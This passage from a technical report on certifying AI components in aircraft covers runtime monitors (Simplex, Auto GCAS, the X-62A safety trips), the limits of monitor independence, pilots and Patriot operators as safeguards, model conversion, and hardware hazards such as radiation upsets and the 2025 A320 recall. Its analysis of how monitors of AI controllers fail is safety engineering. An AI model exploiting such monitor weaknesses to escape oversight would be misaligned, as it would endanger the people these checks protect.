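ASTM limits the protection to conditions in which the monitor can detect the problem and a recovery function can still solve it. This limit is important for landing. An aeroplane cannot stop in the air, so its fallback is usually to circle at a safe height. A landing system can climb away from a bad approach only if the engines work and enough height and fuel remain. If the network gives wrong guidance just above the runway, there may be no time for the monitor to help.

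Developers can change the network without repeating the assurance work on the monitor and the backup, as long as neither depends on how the network works. This is probably the design's greatest practical advantage. But the strict requirements then apply to the monitor and the backup. ASTM bases their assurance level on how severe a network failure would be, so on a large aeroplane landing with no pilot they would need level A. Hobbs and colleagues ask "who checks the checker?" Most supporters of Simplex answer that the checker should be simple, with a short switching rule and recovery manoeuvres planned in advance.

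*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) allows the backup to be complex, even a neural network. The monitor accepts a command only if it can verify that a safe plan would still exist afterwards, and it stores the last plan that passed. If the backup then proposes a plan that fails the check, the aircraft follows the stored one. In simulations of groups of F-16s, this provably prevented collisions even though the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands. Like any such proof, the proof of safety depends on the model of how the aircraft moves.

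ASTM and Hobbs and colleagues caution against using a monitor to make up for a bad controller. Each time the controller fails, there is another chance that the monitor will miss it. The added parts can also fail. Where a simple controller would do the whole job, Hobbs and colleagues recommend using it without a monitor.

### The record of Auto GCAS

Auto GCAS runs on rules that engineers wrote, so its record is evidence about monitors, not trained models. Its designers ranked preventing collisions third among its requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to pilots accepting the system. Auto GCAS stays inactive during landing and aerial refuelling, and when the aircraft is too slow for the recovery manoeuvre. It must also stay inactive when a system it relies on has failed, because with a faulty navigation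 unit it might roll the jet upside down and pull it into the ground. The pilot can interrupt a recovery, reduce the safety buffers for low flying, or turn the system off.

Acting early would be safer but would annoy pilots, who might then turn the system off and lose its protection. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground at various angles and speeds and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. Based on the results, the developers decided to count a recovery as a nuisance if it begins more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which it could still work. One pilot in a later psychological study thought that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off.

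Air Combat Command reports that testing up to 2010 included 103 flights and 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure. By the 3/p rule, the failure rate is below about 0.18 percent per pull-up if the pull-ups were independent. If pull-ups on the same flight tended to succeed or fail together, the 103 flights would support only a weaker limit of about 3 percent.

The Air Force began fitting the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System to F-16s in September 2014, and according to Air & Space Forces Magazine it saved two pilots within four months. The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Credits AGCAS For Saving F-22s And Their Pilots* (2022) reports the Air Force Safety Center's count of 12 F-16s and three F-22s saved. These saves are stronger evidence than most monitor interventions, because a diving jet with an unconscious pilot would almost certainly have crashed. Air Force Research Laboratory's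 *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* attributes 75 percent of F-16 fatalities to flying a working aircraft into the ground, and estimates that the system can prevent 98 percent of these.

Auto GCAS works only with satellite positioning and a digital terrain map, and it does not prevent mid-air collisions, which cause about 24 percent of F-16 losses, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life saving collision avoidance technology*. In 2017 the laboratory successfully flew a version that handles both ground and mid-air collisions, but could not put it into service without a suitable encrypted data link between aircraft. The US Navy will install the original system on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week, and Israel will install it on F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой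 предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026).

### What independence is worth

Monitors are attractive because failure probabilities multiply. Suppose an AI component fails dangerously at a rate of 10⁻³ per hour, and the monitor and backup miss one failure in 10,000. Uncaught failures then occur at 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷ per hour, the limit for a Hazardous condition on a large aeroplane. Demonstrating that rate directly would take 30 million hours without a failure, but a well-funded company could demonstrate the two factors separately with 3,000 hours of testing for the AI component and 30,000 staged failures for the monitor.

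This calculation assumes that the monitor works just as well when the AI component has failed as at any other time. If 1 percent of the AI component's failures have a cause that also blinds the monitor, the rate becomes

10⁻³ × (0.01 + 0.99 × 10⁻⁴) ≈ 10⁻⁵

which is a hundred times higher.

| Share of AI failures that also blind the monitor | Uncaught failures per hour |
|---|---|
| None | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
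| 0.01% | 2.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 0.1% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |

Improving the monitor barely helps once shared causes dominate. With a 1 percent share, a monitor that never missed any other failure would lower the total by only about 1 percent. A company also cannot easily measure the share. To show with 95 percent confidence that it is below 0.01 percent, the company would have to observe 30,000 real failures of the AI component, none of which blinded the monitor. At 10⁻³ failures per hour, that would take 30 million flight hours, which is as much testing as the monitor was supposed to make unnecessary. Staged failures are no substitute, because the engineers who stage them will tend to leave out any shared cause they have not thought of.

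The argument that a monitor is independent of the AI component it checks has to come mostly from the design, such as separate sensors, computers, power supplies and development teams. A second camera would be a poor basis for monitoring a camera-based landing network, since glare could affect both cameras. Glare would not affect satellite positioning, but a monitor that relied on it would be unavailable if someone jammed the signals, which is the situation for which the airline bought the camera.

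A monitor can also fail without anyone noticing, because it rarely has to intervene. If it fails at a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour and technicians test it every 100 hours, it will be out of action about 0.5 percent of the time. If the component it monitors fails at a rate of 10⁻³ per hour, 5 × 10⁻⁶ failures per hour will go uncaught for this reason alone. An automatic test before every one-hour flight would reduce this to 5 × 10⁻⁸.

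### The X-62A tests

The US Air Force Test Pilot School has relied on a monitor to fly trained agents in its X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16, although nobody had shown that the agents were safe. According to The Air Current, a system of "safety trips" monitors over 200 limits that keep the aircraft within a safe operating range. When the aircraft approaches a limit, the system disconnects the experimental controller, steadies the aircraft and gives control to a human safety pilot. Engineers proved this system in the late 1990s, and the school left it unchanged when it upgraded the aircraft for AI in 2022. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, said that no AI flight had been riskier than ordinary F-16 flying.

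In December 2022, AI agents flew the X-62A on 12 test flights. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory said the safety trips let the team update an agent and fly it again within hours without airworthiness problems. In 2023 the programme moved on to mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the team changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 test flights. The safety pilots could disconnect the AI themselves but never needed to during the dogfights.

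The agents took on harder tasks in later tests. Army Recognition's *U.S. Air Force's X-62A aircraft hosts Lockheed Martin's tactical AI* describes an agent that evaded a simulated missile while staying within the aircraft's structural and handling limits. According to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026), another agent then used a real infrared sensor to intercept a live T-38 jet. Earlier tests had used simulated target data. The agent flew 27 intercepts in eight flights, after engineers had spent three months integrating the agents and testing them on the ground.

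These tests are strong evidence that a trusted monitor and a safety pilot let engineers try unproven agents on a real fighter and change them quickly without certifying each version. They are much weaker evidence about the agents themselves. Even if all 27 intercepts succeeded and were independent, they would only show a failure rate below about 11 percent. The 21 earlier flights tested software that kept changing. No pilot used the switch, but that does not show how often the automatic trips intervened.

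Aircraft in service would lack some of the protection that test aircraft have. Combat drones such as the YFQ-42A have no safety pilot to take over after a monitor trips. They would need a backup that can finish the flight, which Hobbs and colleagues call a reversionary controller. Auto GCAS, by contrast, only has to get the aircraft out of immediate danger. Steadying the aircraft is sensible over a test range, but in combat it might make the aircraft an easy target.

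### Why tactical goals are harder to monitor

A monitor can compare a fighter's speed or acceleration with a numerical limit, but to enforce a rule such as "never attack a friendly aircraft", it must also identify which aircraft are friendly. If it relies on the agent's identification, it will repeat the agent's mistakes. To identify aircraft independently, it needs a second recognition system, which may be as hard to certify as the first and may fail on the same inputs.

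In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) discuss the same problem for vehicles and robots in general. Safety rules concern objects and their relationships, while a network's inputs are pixels. They suggest that trained models should produce an explicit description of the scene, with objects, positions and degrees of uncertainty, for conventional software to check. The models would also have to report "unknown" when they cannot determine something. Engineers could then write rules about objects, but Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that recognition errors would carry over into the description.

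It is also unclear what the backup should do. Pulling up is nearly always right when the ground is close, but holding fire to protect a friendly aircraft may lead to the deaths of the people the weapon was defending. The condition for switching to the backup is also harder to apply. Physics determines the last moment at which a jet can avoid a hill, but a tactical mistake may become irreversible minutes before anyone can see its effects.

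Some mission rules are fairly easy to monitor. A conventional program can enforce a minimum distance from other aircraft, keep the agent inside a permitted area, or block weapon release outside it. These rules limit the damage from bad tactics, but they can conflict. Hobbs and colleagues describe a modular design that deals with the most urgent danger first, so an aircraft avoiding the ground might leave its permitted area. A single system that considered both limits could choose a better manoeuvre, but it would cost more and take longer to develop.

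### The pilot as a second safeguard

When designers cannot build an adequate monitor, they often rely on a person instead. The same switching condition applies, but the person has to notice the problem, understand it, decide what to do and act. If a landing network goes wrong 500 metres from touchdown in an aircraft travelling at 35 metres per second, the pilot has about 14 seconds to do this. At 100 metres, the pilot has about three seconds. In the X-62A dogfights, the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, a distance they would cover in 1.1 seconds if that was their closing speed. No safety pilot could be expected to recognise and correct a bad manoeuvre in that time, so the automatic trips were very important.

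Long periods without failures make the pilot a weaker safeguard. A pilot who flies 500 hours a year with a component that fails once in 1,000 hours will see a failure every two years on average. If the manufacturer improves the component to one failure in 100,000 hours, most pilots will never see one, so they will have little reason to keep checking it and less practice at flying without it. Regular hand-flying and simulator training can preserve some of that skill. The improvement is still worthwhile, but the safety assessment should lower its estimate of the share of errors the pilot will catch. Assumptions about how quickly pilots would respond to a failure also played a part in the 737 MAX crashes.

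Hobbs and colleagues note that people tend to assume at first that a machine is perfect, then lose trust quickly once it makes errors. Test pilots trusted Auto GCAS more after learning that it was 98 percent reliable. But its rules are simple enough that a pilot can learn when it will act, and its manoeuvre resembles what pilots learn to do themselves. Pilots would have much less basis for trusting a trained network with irregular errors.

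A manufacturer that wants certification credit for the pilot as a safeguard should measure how well ordinary crews perform with the actual component. It could insert rare errors into simulated flights and count how many the crews correct in time. If crews corrected all of 300 independent errors in time, the miss rate would probably be below 1 percent. This result would still be somewhat optimistic, because crews who know they are being tested watch more closely than crews who have had many uneventful landings.

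### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, the American Patriot air-defence system was involved in three friendly-fire incidents, two of them fatal. Patriot used conventional software, but the incidents are among the clearest examples of operators failing to correct an automated system.

The first occurred on 23 March 2003, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*, although US Central Command dated it to 22 March. A Patriot battery protecting an airfield in northern Kuwait shot down a British Tornado bomber and killed its crew, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004) reported that the battery's crew had 60 seconds to decide. According to Aerospace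 Daily & Defense Report, Central Command blamed a fault in the Tornado's transponder, the device that answers coded "friend or foe" signals. It also found that the Patriot crew had followed their procedures and had fired in what they believed was self-defence.

On 2 April two US Navy F/A-18 fighters were flying back to their carrier past Karbala, in central Iraq. A Patriot battery mistook one of them for an Iraqi missile and told its air-defence headquarters, which also labelled the track as a missile, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. Patriot missiles destroyed the jet and killed the pilot. In the third case, a Patriot system wrongly tracked a US F-16, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy missile site and attacked its radar, but nobody was hurt.

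The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, investigated Patriot's performance. It judged the system a substantial success against ballistic missiles. Patriot had engaged all nine that threatened the areas it was defending, with eight successes and one probable success. For the friendly-fire cases, the Board described complex chains of events whose exact causes were often impossible to establish, but it identified three main shortfalls:

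- The friend-or-foe identification system performed very poorly. Exercises had already revealed this, and the Board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.
- Patriot batteries, radar aircraft and warships did not share and combine their data well enough, so a battery could be "very much alone".
- Patriot's procedures, displays and software suited heavy missile attacks. Its operation was largely automatic, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software.

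The actual conditions were very different, with coalition aircraft flying about 41,000 missions, or over 4,000 for every enemy missile. The two mistaken shootings amounted to only about 0.005 percent of those flights, but 18 percent of the 11 engagements in these figures. When nearly everything in the sky is friendly, a substantial share of even a very accurate classifier's alarms will be false, and an operator who trusts them will act on them. Philip Coyle, a former head of operational testing at the Pentagon, made a similar point to the Los Angeles Times, saying that the coalition controlled the air, so almost any aircraft there had to be American or British.

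According to SpaceNews's summary, the Board thought Patriot had been given too much autonomy. That is fair, but it omits how little information the people involved had. Patriot showed operators its conclusions as icons on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review, so an operator who checked the screen was largely checking the computer's output against itself. In the F/A-18 case, a second group of people reviewed the track and still got it wrong.

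The Board recommended more operator control over major actions, better identification and better sharing of data between systems. More operator control would probably achieve little without the other two changes, and an operator who pauses to check each target may be too slow in a heavy missile attack. The Board expected future wars to require defence against missiles and aircraft at the same time, which would make it harder to choose between checking targets and firing quickly. The operator's need for good information also matters for rules that require "human judgment" over the use of weapons, since a person can approve a shot without having any independent basis for judging it.

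### What EASA asks for

EASA's rules for AI levels 1 and 2 depend heavily on a person who can understand and overrule the component. In its 2026 summary, EASA asks for a "clear and workable human role" and for information that lets users understand the system's purpose, assumptions and limits. The detail of an explanation should suit the safety and operational context. If a pilot could override a level 2 landing system at any time but could not recognise an error before it was too late, the pilot's role would not be workable.

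Engineers and pilots need different explanations of an AI system's behaviour. An engineer investigating a failure may spend days studying which parts of an image influenced the network, while a pilot on final approach needs a short message, for example that the camera and the satellite receiver disagree about the runway's position by 40 metres. EASA covers explainability for developers and post-flight analysts in its chapter on AI assurance, and has a separate chapter on human factors.

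Such a message is useful because it compares two sources. An explanation that comes only from the network, such as an outline around the area it has identified as the runway, may be as wrong as the guidance and make that guidance more convincing. If the network has mistaken a straight road beside the airfield for the runway, a neat outline around the road could persuade the pilot to continue. Tests with crews can show whether an explanation helps them catch errors or only makes them more confident. In a dogfight at closing speeds like the X-62A's, there would be no time to read an explanation, so it could only help the people who study the flight afterwards.

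## Processors, memory and other hardware hazards

The network, its monitor and the display that warns the pilot all run on computer hardware. The aircraft runs a converted copy of the trained network on a chip that is slower than the developers' workstation and may be hot, short of memory and exposed to radiation. Results from the workstation apply to the aircraft only if the converted copy produces the same outputs as the original and produces them on time.

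### From the trained model to the aircraft's processor

Training software stores a neural network as a graph of operations plus the parameters those operations use. The developer exports both to an exchange format, converts the graph into source code, and compiles the code into instructions for the aircraft's processor. Any of these steps can change the network's outputs.

About half of the engineers surveyed for *Analysis of Failures and Risks in Deep Learning Model Converters* (2023) used the exchange format ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange). By 2023, ONNX had reached its 18th set of operations, after 149 additions and 217 updates. If the program that writes a file and the program that reads it use different versions of an operation, the aircraft may run a slightly different network from the one engineers tested.

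Reducing number precision is a more deliberate change. Training programs commonly store parameters as 32-bit floating-point numbers, which keep about seven significant digits, and engineers often cut these to 16 or 8 bits. An 8-bit parameter can take only 256 values. If a layer's parameters run from −1 to 1, neighbouring values are about 0.008 apart, so a parameter of 0.003 becomes zero. One such error has little effect, but the conversion introduces millions of them at once.

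Even at full precision, the order in which numbers are added can change the result. Near 100,000,000, the numbers that 32-bit arithmetic can represent are eight apart, so adding 1 to 100,000,000 has no effect. Computing 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 from left to right therefore gives 0, but doing the subtraction before adding the 1 gives 1. Compilers may reorder sums to make them faster, and chips that add many numbers in parallel may do so in an order that nobody specified.

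Compilers can also merge a multiplication and an addition into a single instruction, called a fused multiply-add, which rounds once instead of twice. With three-digit numbers, 1.23 × 4.56 rounds to 5.61, and subtracting 5.60 leaves 0.01. A processor that rounds only at the end gets 0.0088, which is more accurate but differs from the result the engineers measured.

### The helicopter weight estimator

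*Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (Valot, Mechouche and colleagues, 2026) follows one network through all of these steps. Helicopters have no sensor for their own weight, so operators estimate it by adding up deliberately pessimistic figures for the airframe, crew, fuel and load. The team, from Airbus Helicopters and the French research laboratory ONERA, trained the network on data from Airbus's fleet to estimate the weight at take-off. The network uses 14 measurements, such as speed, altitude and engine power, sampled 25 times at half-second intervals. The team assumed that the function needs assurance level C.

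No one can specify the correct weight for every possible set of readings, so the team wrote statistical requirements and checked them on 2,110 test samples.

| Measure | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, as a share of maximum take-off weight | Below 3% | 1.9% |
| Upper limit on that average, with 99% confidence | Below 3.15% | Below 2% |
| Share of the variation in weight that the estimates explain | Above 80% | 84.9% |
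| Lower limit on that share, with 99% confidence | Above 76% | Above 82.8% |

For a five-tonne helicopter, an average error of 1.9 percent is 95 kilograms, or roughly one passenger. The requirements limit only averages, so the network could pass even with much larger errors on a few take-offs. That is probably acceptable for deciding when to replace worn parts, but less so for a terrain warning, which has to be right on each flight.

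The team exported the network to ONNX, then redrew its calculations in Scade, a design tool with a code generator that is already qualified for aviation use. A script copied the parameters into a separate data file with a checksum, a number calculated from the file's contents to detect changes. The team also replaced functions in the network that are slow to compute, or that can produce arbitrarily large numbers, with simple limits that keep each value between 0 and 1. If this reduces accuracy, the developers have to train the network further. With these limits, the team could calculate the largest value that each layer can reach and prove that no number would overflow its storage.

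Valot and colleagues required the converted network to match the trained one bit for bit. They compiled nine versions for two avionics processors, and eight of them matched on every test input. The ninth failed because its compiler used fused multiply-add, and it matched once the team switched that off. The 16-bit integer versions were presumably compared with a 16-bit form of the trained network, since they could hardly reproduce 32-bit results exactly. An exact match means the developer doesn't have to repeat the workstation's accuracy measurements on the aircraft.

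The evidence on timing is more limited. The network had to produce one estimate per millisecond, and it was small enough that speed was not a problem. But the team timed the network only on its own. The worst-case time depends on the other software sharing the processor, and the team left it to be determined in a full development programme.

Keeping the parameters in a separate file lets the company retrain the network without changing the certified code. In *Toward Certification*, Valot and colleagues partly answer the objection to this idea by capping the total size of the parameters and designing the code to be safe for any file within the cap. That protects against numerical failures, but a retrained network could still estimate weights badly, so its accuracy needs retesting.

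### Fixing the meaning of a model

Valot and colleagues preserved the network's exact meaning by redrawing it and having people check the result against the ONNX file. This is practical for one small network but would be tedious for a large one. Other researchers want to remove the ambiguity from the file format. *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation* (2023) extends a different exchange format to describe how the calculations run as well. Engineers can then split the work between processors without changing what the network computes, and reviewers can trace how they did it. That project led to a working group on a version of ONNX for aeronautics.

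A related effort called SONNX gives exact mathematical definitions to the operations in a restricted version of ONNX. Valot, who is one of SONNX's authors, and colleagues find it promising but object that its usefulness depends on qualified tools that can read and write the format, which few people in machine learning use. They add that SONNX fixes exactly how to carry out each operation, which rules out shortcuts that suit a particular chip and so makes the network run more slowly.

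How much this matters depends on the processor. On a simple chip with a small network, exactness adds little computing time and makes the safety argument much shorter. A large image network on a parallel processor may be too slow without the shortcuts. Its developer would then have to accept small differences and show, over many inputs, that they stay small.

### Cores that compete for memory

Most modern processors have several cores, each of which can run a different program. The cores usually share memory and the connections to it, so a program on one core may have to wait while another core uses them. EASA's *AMC 20-193 Use of multi-core processors* (2022) calls any feature of the chip that permits this an interference channel. The FAA's *Use of Multi-Core Processors* (2024) is nearly identical and warns that a program's worst-case running time may increase significantly when other cores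 are busy.

Neural networks use a lot of memory. A network with ten million 32-bit parameters occupies 40 megabytes, typically too much for the small, fast memory next to a core. The processor therefore fetches most of it again for each image, which means up to 400 megabytes a second at ten images a second. Suppose the landing network takes 80 milliseconds per image when it runs alone and has 100 milliseconds available. If a moving-map program on another core makes it take 50% longer, or 120 milliseconds, it falls further behind with every image or has to skip some. The network may also slow the map program, or the monitor meant to catch the network's mistakes.

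The guidance applies at levels A to C. The applicant has to find the interference channels, verify that its remedy for each one works, and show that the programs together never need more than the chip can supply. It can assign each program to a fixed core, or use what regulators call robust partitioning, which guarantees each program a share of time and memory that no other program can take. At level C an applicant may skip the interference analysis if its safety assessment doesn't depend on partitioning, but this restricts how it may test the software.

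These tests need the real chip with all its software running. The FAA reasons that interference happens inside proprietary mechanisms, so simulating them is less likely to reveal errors. The FAA's guidance doesn't cover simultaneous multithreading, in which one core runs several programs at once, because industry and regulators don't yet know enough about it.

### Graphics processors and AI accelerators

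Graphics processors and neural-network accelerators are much faster than ordinary cores because they do thousands of calculations in parallel. They are also harder to examine, because manufacturers seldom publish how a chip schedules its calculations, and the driver software is often secret too. Researchers have had to work out some of the scheduling rules by experiment, and a new chip or driver version may change them.

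The multicore rules exempt cores linked only by conventional data buses, a category that includes graphics processors and co-processors controlled by another core. This exemption suits a separate chip that draws a cockpit display. It does not seem to cover the many AI accelerators that sit on the same chip as the main cores and share their memory, because the rules are about shared memory.

DO-254 applies to hardware in any case. For a chip that the company designs, including a programmable chip it configures as an accelerator, the standard calls for much the same chain of requirements, design records and tests as DO-178C does for software. A company that buys a commercial chip cannot supply those records, because the manufacturer holds them, probably not in the required form. For complex commercial devices, AMC 20-152A and its American counterpart, AC 20-152A, instead require the applicant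 to review the manufacturer's list of known faults and show that it uses the device within its limits. At levels A and B, the applicant must also show that unused functions cannot disturb the ones in use, and that the design can handle an accidental change to a critical setting.

This is workable for a processor that many industries have used for ten years, because the list of known faults grows with use. It is harder for an AI accelerator that has been on sale for one year and that the manufacturer will replace the next. An older, slower chip may be easier to certify, judging by the weight estimator's processors, but the network must be small enough to run on it.

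### Radiation upsets

Cosmic rays hit the upper atmosphere and produce showers of neutrons. A neutron that strikes a chip can change a stored 0 to a 1 or the reverse without damaging anything, which engineers call a single event upset. The expected number of upsets per hour is

bits × sensitivity of each bit × neutron flux

The international standard IEC 62396 uses a flux of about 6,000 neutrons per square centimetre per hour at 40,000 feet. A typical published sensitivity for the fast memory inside processors is around 10⁻¹⁴ square centimetres per bit, which is the size of the target that the bit presents. Ten million 32-bit parameters make 3.2 × 10⁸ bits, so if all of them are in such memory the rate is

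3.2 × 10⁸ × 10⁻¹⁴ × 6,000 ≈ 0.019 per hour

or one upset every 52 flight hours. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would have nearly 6,000 a year.

This estimate could easily be ten times too low or too high. *Single Event Upset*, from the Belgian space-weather centre SIDC, cites a rate of around 60 errors per hour per gigabyte at the peak of the solar storm of November 2025, when radiation at cruising altitude rose to nearly ten times its normal level. If errors rise in proportion to radiation, the normal rate would be about six per hour per gigabyte, compared with 0.5 in the calculation above. Main memory is often much less sensitive than fast memory, and chips differ, so a manufacturer needs to test its own parts in a neutron beam.

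The effect of an upset depends on which bit it hits. The table shows this for a parameter of 0.5 stored in the usual 32-bit format.

| Bit that flips | New value |
|---|---|
| Last digit | 0.50000006 |
| First digit after the leading one | 0.75 |
| Sign | −0.5 |
| Highest bit of the exponent | 1.7 × 10³⁸ |

Researchers study this by fault injection, flipping stored bits on purpose and rerunning the network. They have generally found that most flips barely change the output and a few, mostly in the exponent, ruin it. One bit in 32 is the highest exponent bit, and for parameters smaller than 2 it is always zero, so flipping it makes the parameter enormous. At 0.019 upsets per hour, an unprotected network would acquire such a parameter about 6 × 10⁻⁴ times per hour. If each one caused a Major failure condition, that rate would be 60 times the limit for a large aeroplane.

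Storing parameters as eight-bit integers limits the damage from a bit flip, because the worst flip moves a parameter by half its range. Methods that save memory, such as Safety Nets, also reduce the risk, because a smaller network has fewer bits to hit. The limits that Valot and colleagues put on each value stop one huge parameter from producing an absurd weight estimate, but the estimate may then settle at the top or bottom of its permitted range, where a pilot could mistake it for a valid one.

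Engineers have known about upsets for decades and have many remedies. *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (Daniels, 2026) describes several of those below. Daniels worked on the Airbus A380's landing gear software, which kept three copies of all critical data, one with every bit inverted, so that it could detect and restore a corrupted copy.

| Remedy | Cost or limit |
|---|---|
| Error-correcting memory | About an eighth more memory for the check bits; does not protect data inside the processor |
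| Repeated checksums, with a fresh copy of the parameters after a mismatch | Processing time; the network may use a wrong value until the next check |
| Three copies of critical values | Three times the memory, plus time to compare them |
| Three computers that vote | About three times the hardware, power and weight |
| Radiation-hardened chips | Bigger, heavier, slower and more power-hungry, so airliners do not use them |

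A network's parameters are fairly easy to protect because they don't change in flight. The weight estimator verifies a checksum of its parameters at startup. A network that runs longer should repeat the check every few seconds, because a parameter corrupted in the first hour of a ten-hour flight could otherwise stay wrong for the other nine. A network's intermediate results change constantly and need other protection, but an error in them usually disappears with the next image.

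Voting also works better against upsets than against misread scenes, because a neutron will almost never corrupt three copies of a network in the same way.

### The A320 recall of 2025

On 30 October 2025, JetBlue Flight 1230, an Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark, pitched nose-down at 35,000 feet in smooth, clear air. According to NTSB Reports (2025), an unofficial archive of US accident investigations, the aircraft lost about 100 feet. Four flight attendants and 18 passengers had minor injuries, and the crew diverted to Tampa. BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from the French accident investigators, adds that the movement lasted four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it. The pitch-down probably happened while control was passing between two elevator aileron computers (ELACs), which move surfaces on the tail and wings.

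Airbus tested possible causes on a simulator connected to real aircraft computers and, according to SIDC, ruled out all but a particle strike. On 28 November Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation might corrupt data critical to the flight controls. In its alert to airlines, reproduced in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*, the company traced the weakness to one model of the computer, ELAC B, running software version L104.

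The same day, EASA's *Emergency Airworthiness Directive 2025-0268-E* (2025) required airlines to go back to the previous version, L103+, before the next flight, except for up to three flights without passengers to reach a place where the work could be done. EASA warned that, in the worst case, the tail surfaces could move far enough to overstress the aircraft's structure. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) added that this could prevent continued safe flight and landing, which the FAA classifies as a catastrophic failure.

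Aviation Week's *EASA Orders Immediate Airbus A320 Flight Control Software Changes* (2025) reported that about 6,000 aircraft were affected, or 60 percent of the A320 family in service. Most needed only the older software, but about 1,000 of the oldest also needed their old hardware reinstalled. The FAA estimated three hours of work for each of some 550 American aircraft. Many airlines finished overnight with few cancellations, but Avianca, with 70 percent of its fleet affected, suspended ticket sales until 8 December. According to SIDC, fewer than 100 aircraft still needed the changes on 1 December.

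Nobody has confirmed the cause. SIDC points out that no solar particle storm was in progress on 30 October, so a cosmic ray from outside the solar system is a more plausible cause than the Sun. Daniels suggests, explicitly as a guess, that L104 added a function that the other computers did not cross-check and that lacked safeguards such as triple copies. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced the emergency order in July, still calls the computer's malfunction a possible contributing factor and does not mention radiation. The US investigation was continuing when NTSB Reports last updated its entry.

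The ELAC runs conventional software, not a trained model, but the case is relevant because a software update seems to have made unchanged hardware more vulnerable. FlightGlobal's *A320 grounding linked to software update* reported that the update was meant to protect against loss of control in flight, so it was presumably a safety improvement. Tests with correct data would not reveal such a weakness. Engineers have to test with deliberately corrupted data, and repeat those tests after an update. A new version of a neural network needs the same tests, even if it scores better on every image.

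The recall was quick largely because an approved earlier version existed and technicians could load it in a few hours. A company that updates a network often should keep the previous version ready and check that it still works with the aircraft's current camera and other equipment.

### Sensors, heat, power and batteries

A computer that works correctly can still act on bad data. In 2008, one of three air-data units on a Qantas Airbus A330 sent false spikes in its readings of the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Two spikes about 1.2 seconds apart caused the flight computers to push the nose down, and more than 100 people were hurt. SIDC notes that investigators considered a particle strike extremely unlikely and blamed a limitation in the software's design. Because that software was conventional, engineers could find the faulty rule and rewrite it. With a neural network, they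 would have to test many spikes to learn how it responds. The weight estimator rejects readings outside its approved ranges, but a believable value from a jammed speed sensor would pass that check.

Many processors slow down when they get too hot, so a network that meets its deadline in a cool laboratory may miss it on an aircraft that has been parked in the sun. EASA notes that features that change a core's speed to save energy may be undesirable for safety-critical software. Switching them off makes the timing steadier but produces more heat, which the aircraft has to remove. Manufacturers test equipment for temperature, vibration and power interruptions under another industry standard, DO-160. Power interruptions are a particular concern for a network because reloading tens of megabytes of parameters takes longer than restarting a small program, and another system has to guide the aircraft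 in the meantime.

Electric aircraft and many backup power supplies depend on lithium batteries. If one cell overheats, its heat can set off the next in a chain reaction called thermal runaway, which produces smoke and fire. In January 2013 the FAA grounded the Boeing 787 after batteries failed on two aircraft within ten days. Boeing had estimated that a battery would emit smoke less than once in ten million flight hours, but the fleet had flown fewer than 100,000. At the estimated rate, the chance of even one such event by then was about 1 percent. Boeing's remedy included a sealed steel enclosure that vents smoke outside. The enclosure adds weight, but it protects the aircraft even if the new estimate is also wrong. An aircraft whose only controller is electronic needs this protection more than most, because a battery fire could destroy both the normal computer and its backup.

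### Ordnance that must ignore the software

Many weapons start their rocket motor or explosive by sending a current through a thin wire, which heats up and ignites a small charge. Radio waves can also produce a current in that wire. Armed forces call this the hazard of electromagnetic radiation to ordnance. The US standard MIL-STD-464 requires a margin of 16.5 decibels where safety is at stake, so radars, radios and data links may induce at most about 15 percent of the largest current that reliably does not fire the device.

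An uncrewed aircraft may carry more transmitters than a crewed one because it needs links to its operators and to other aircraft. Moving an antenna or raising its power can invalidate earlier measurements, even if the weapon is unchanged. Software that decides when to transmit can add to the hazard, so a hardware limit on transmitter power near loaded weapons is safer than relying on an AI component to follow a rule.

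Stray electricity from the aircraft's own wiring is also a danger. In 1967, on the carrier USS *Forrestal*, a power surge fired a rocket from a parked fighter into other armed aircraft, and 134 people died in the fires. The crew had removed a safety pin and connected the rocket's firing cable earlier than the rules normally allowed, which let the surge reach the rocket.

The fuze, which controls when a warhead explodes, has the strictest separation from software. A safe-and-arm device in the fuze blocks the path between the small first charge and the main explosive, or keeps electrical energy from the detonator. The US standard MIL-STD-1316 requires at least two independent safety features, released by different physical conditions. One might release under the acceleration of launch, and the other after a certain distance or time of flight. Before anyone deliberately starts the arming sequence,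 the chance that the fuze arms or fires by accident must be no more than one in a million. Two features that each fail once in 1,000 times would meet this limit, but only if no single cause can defeat both.

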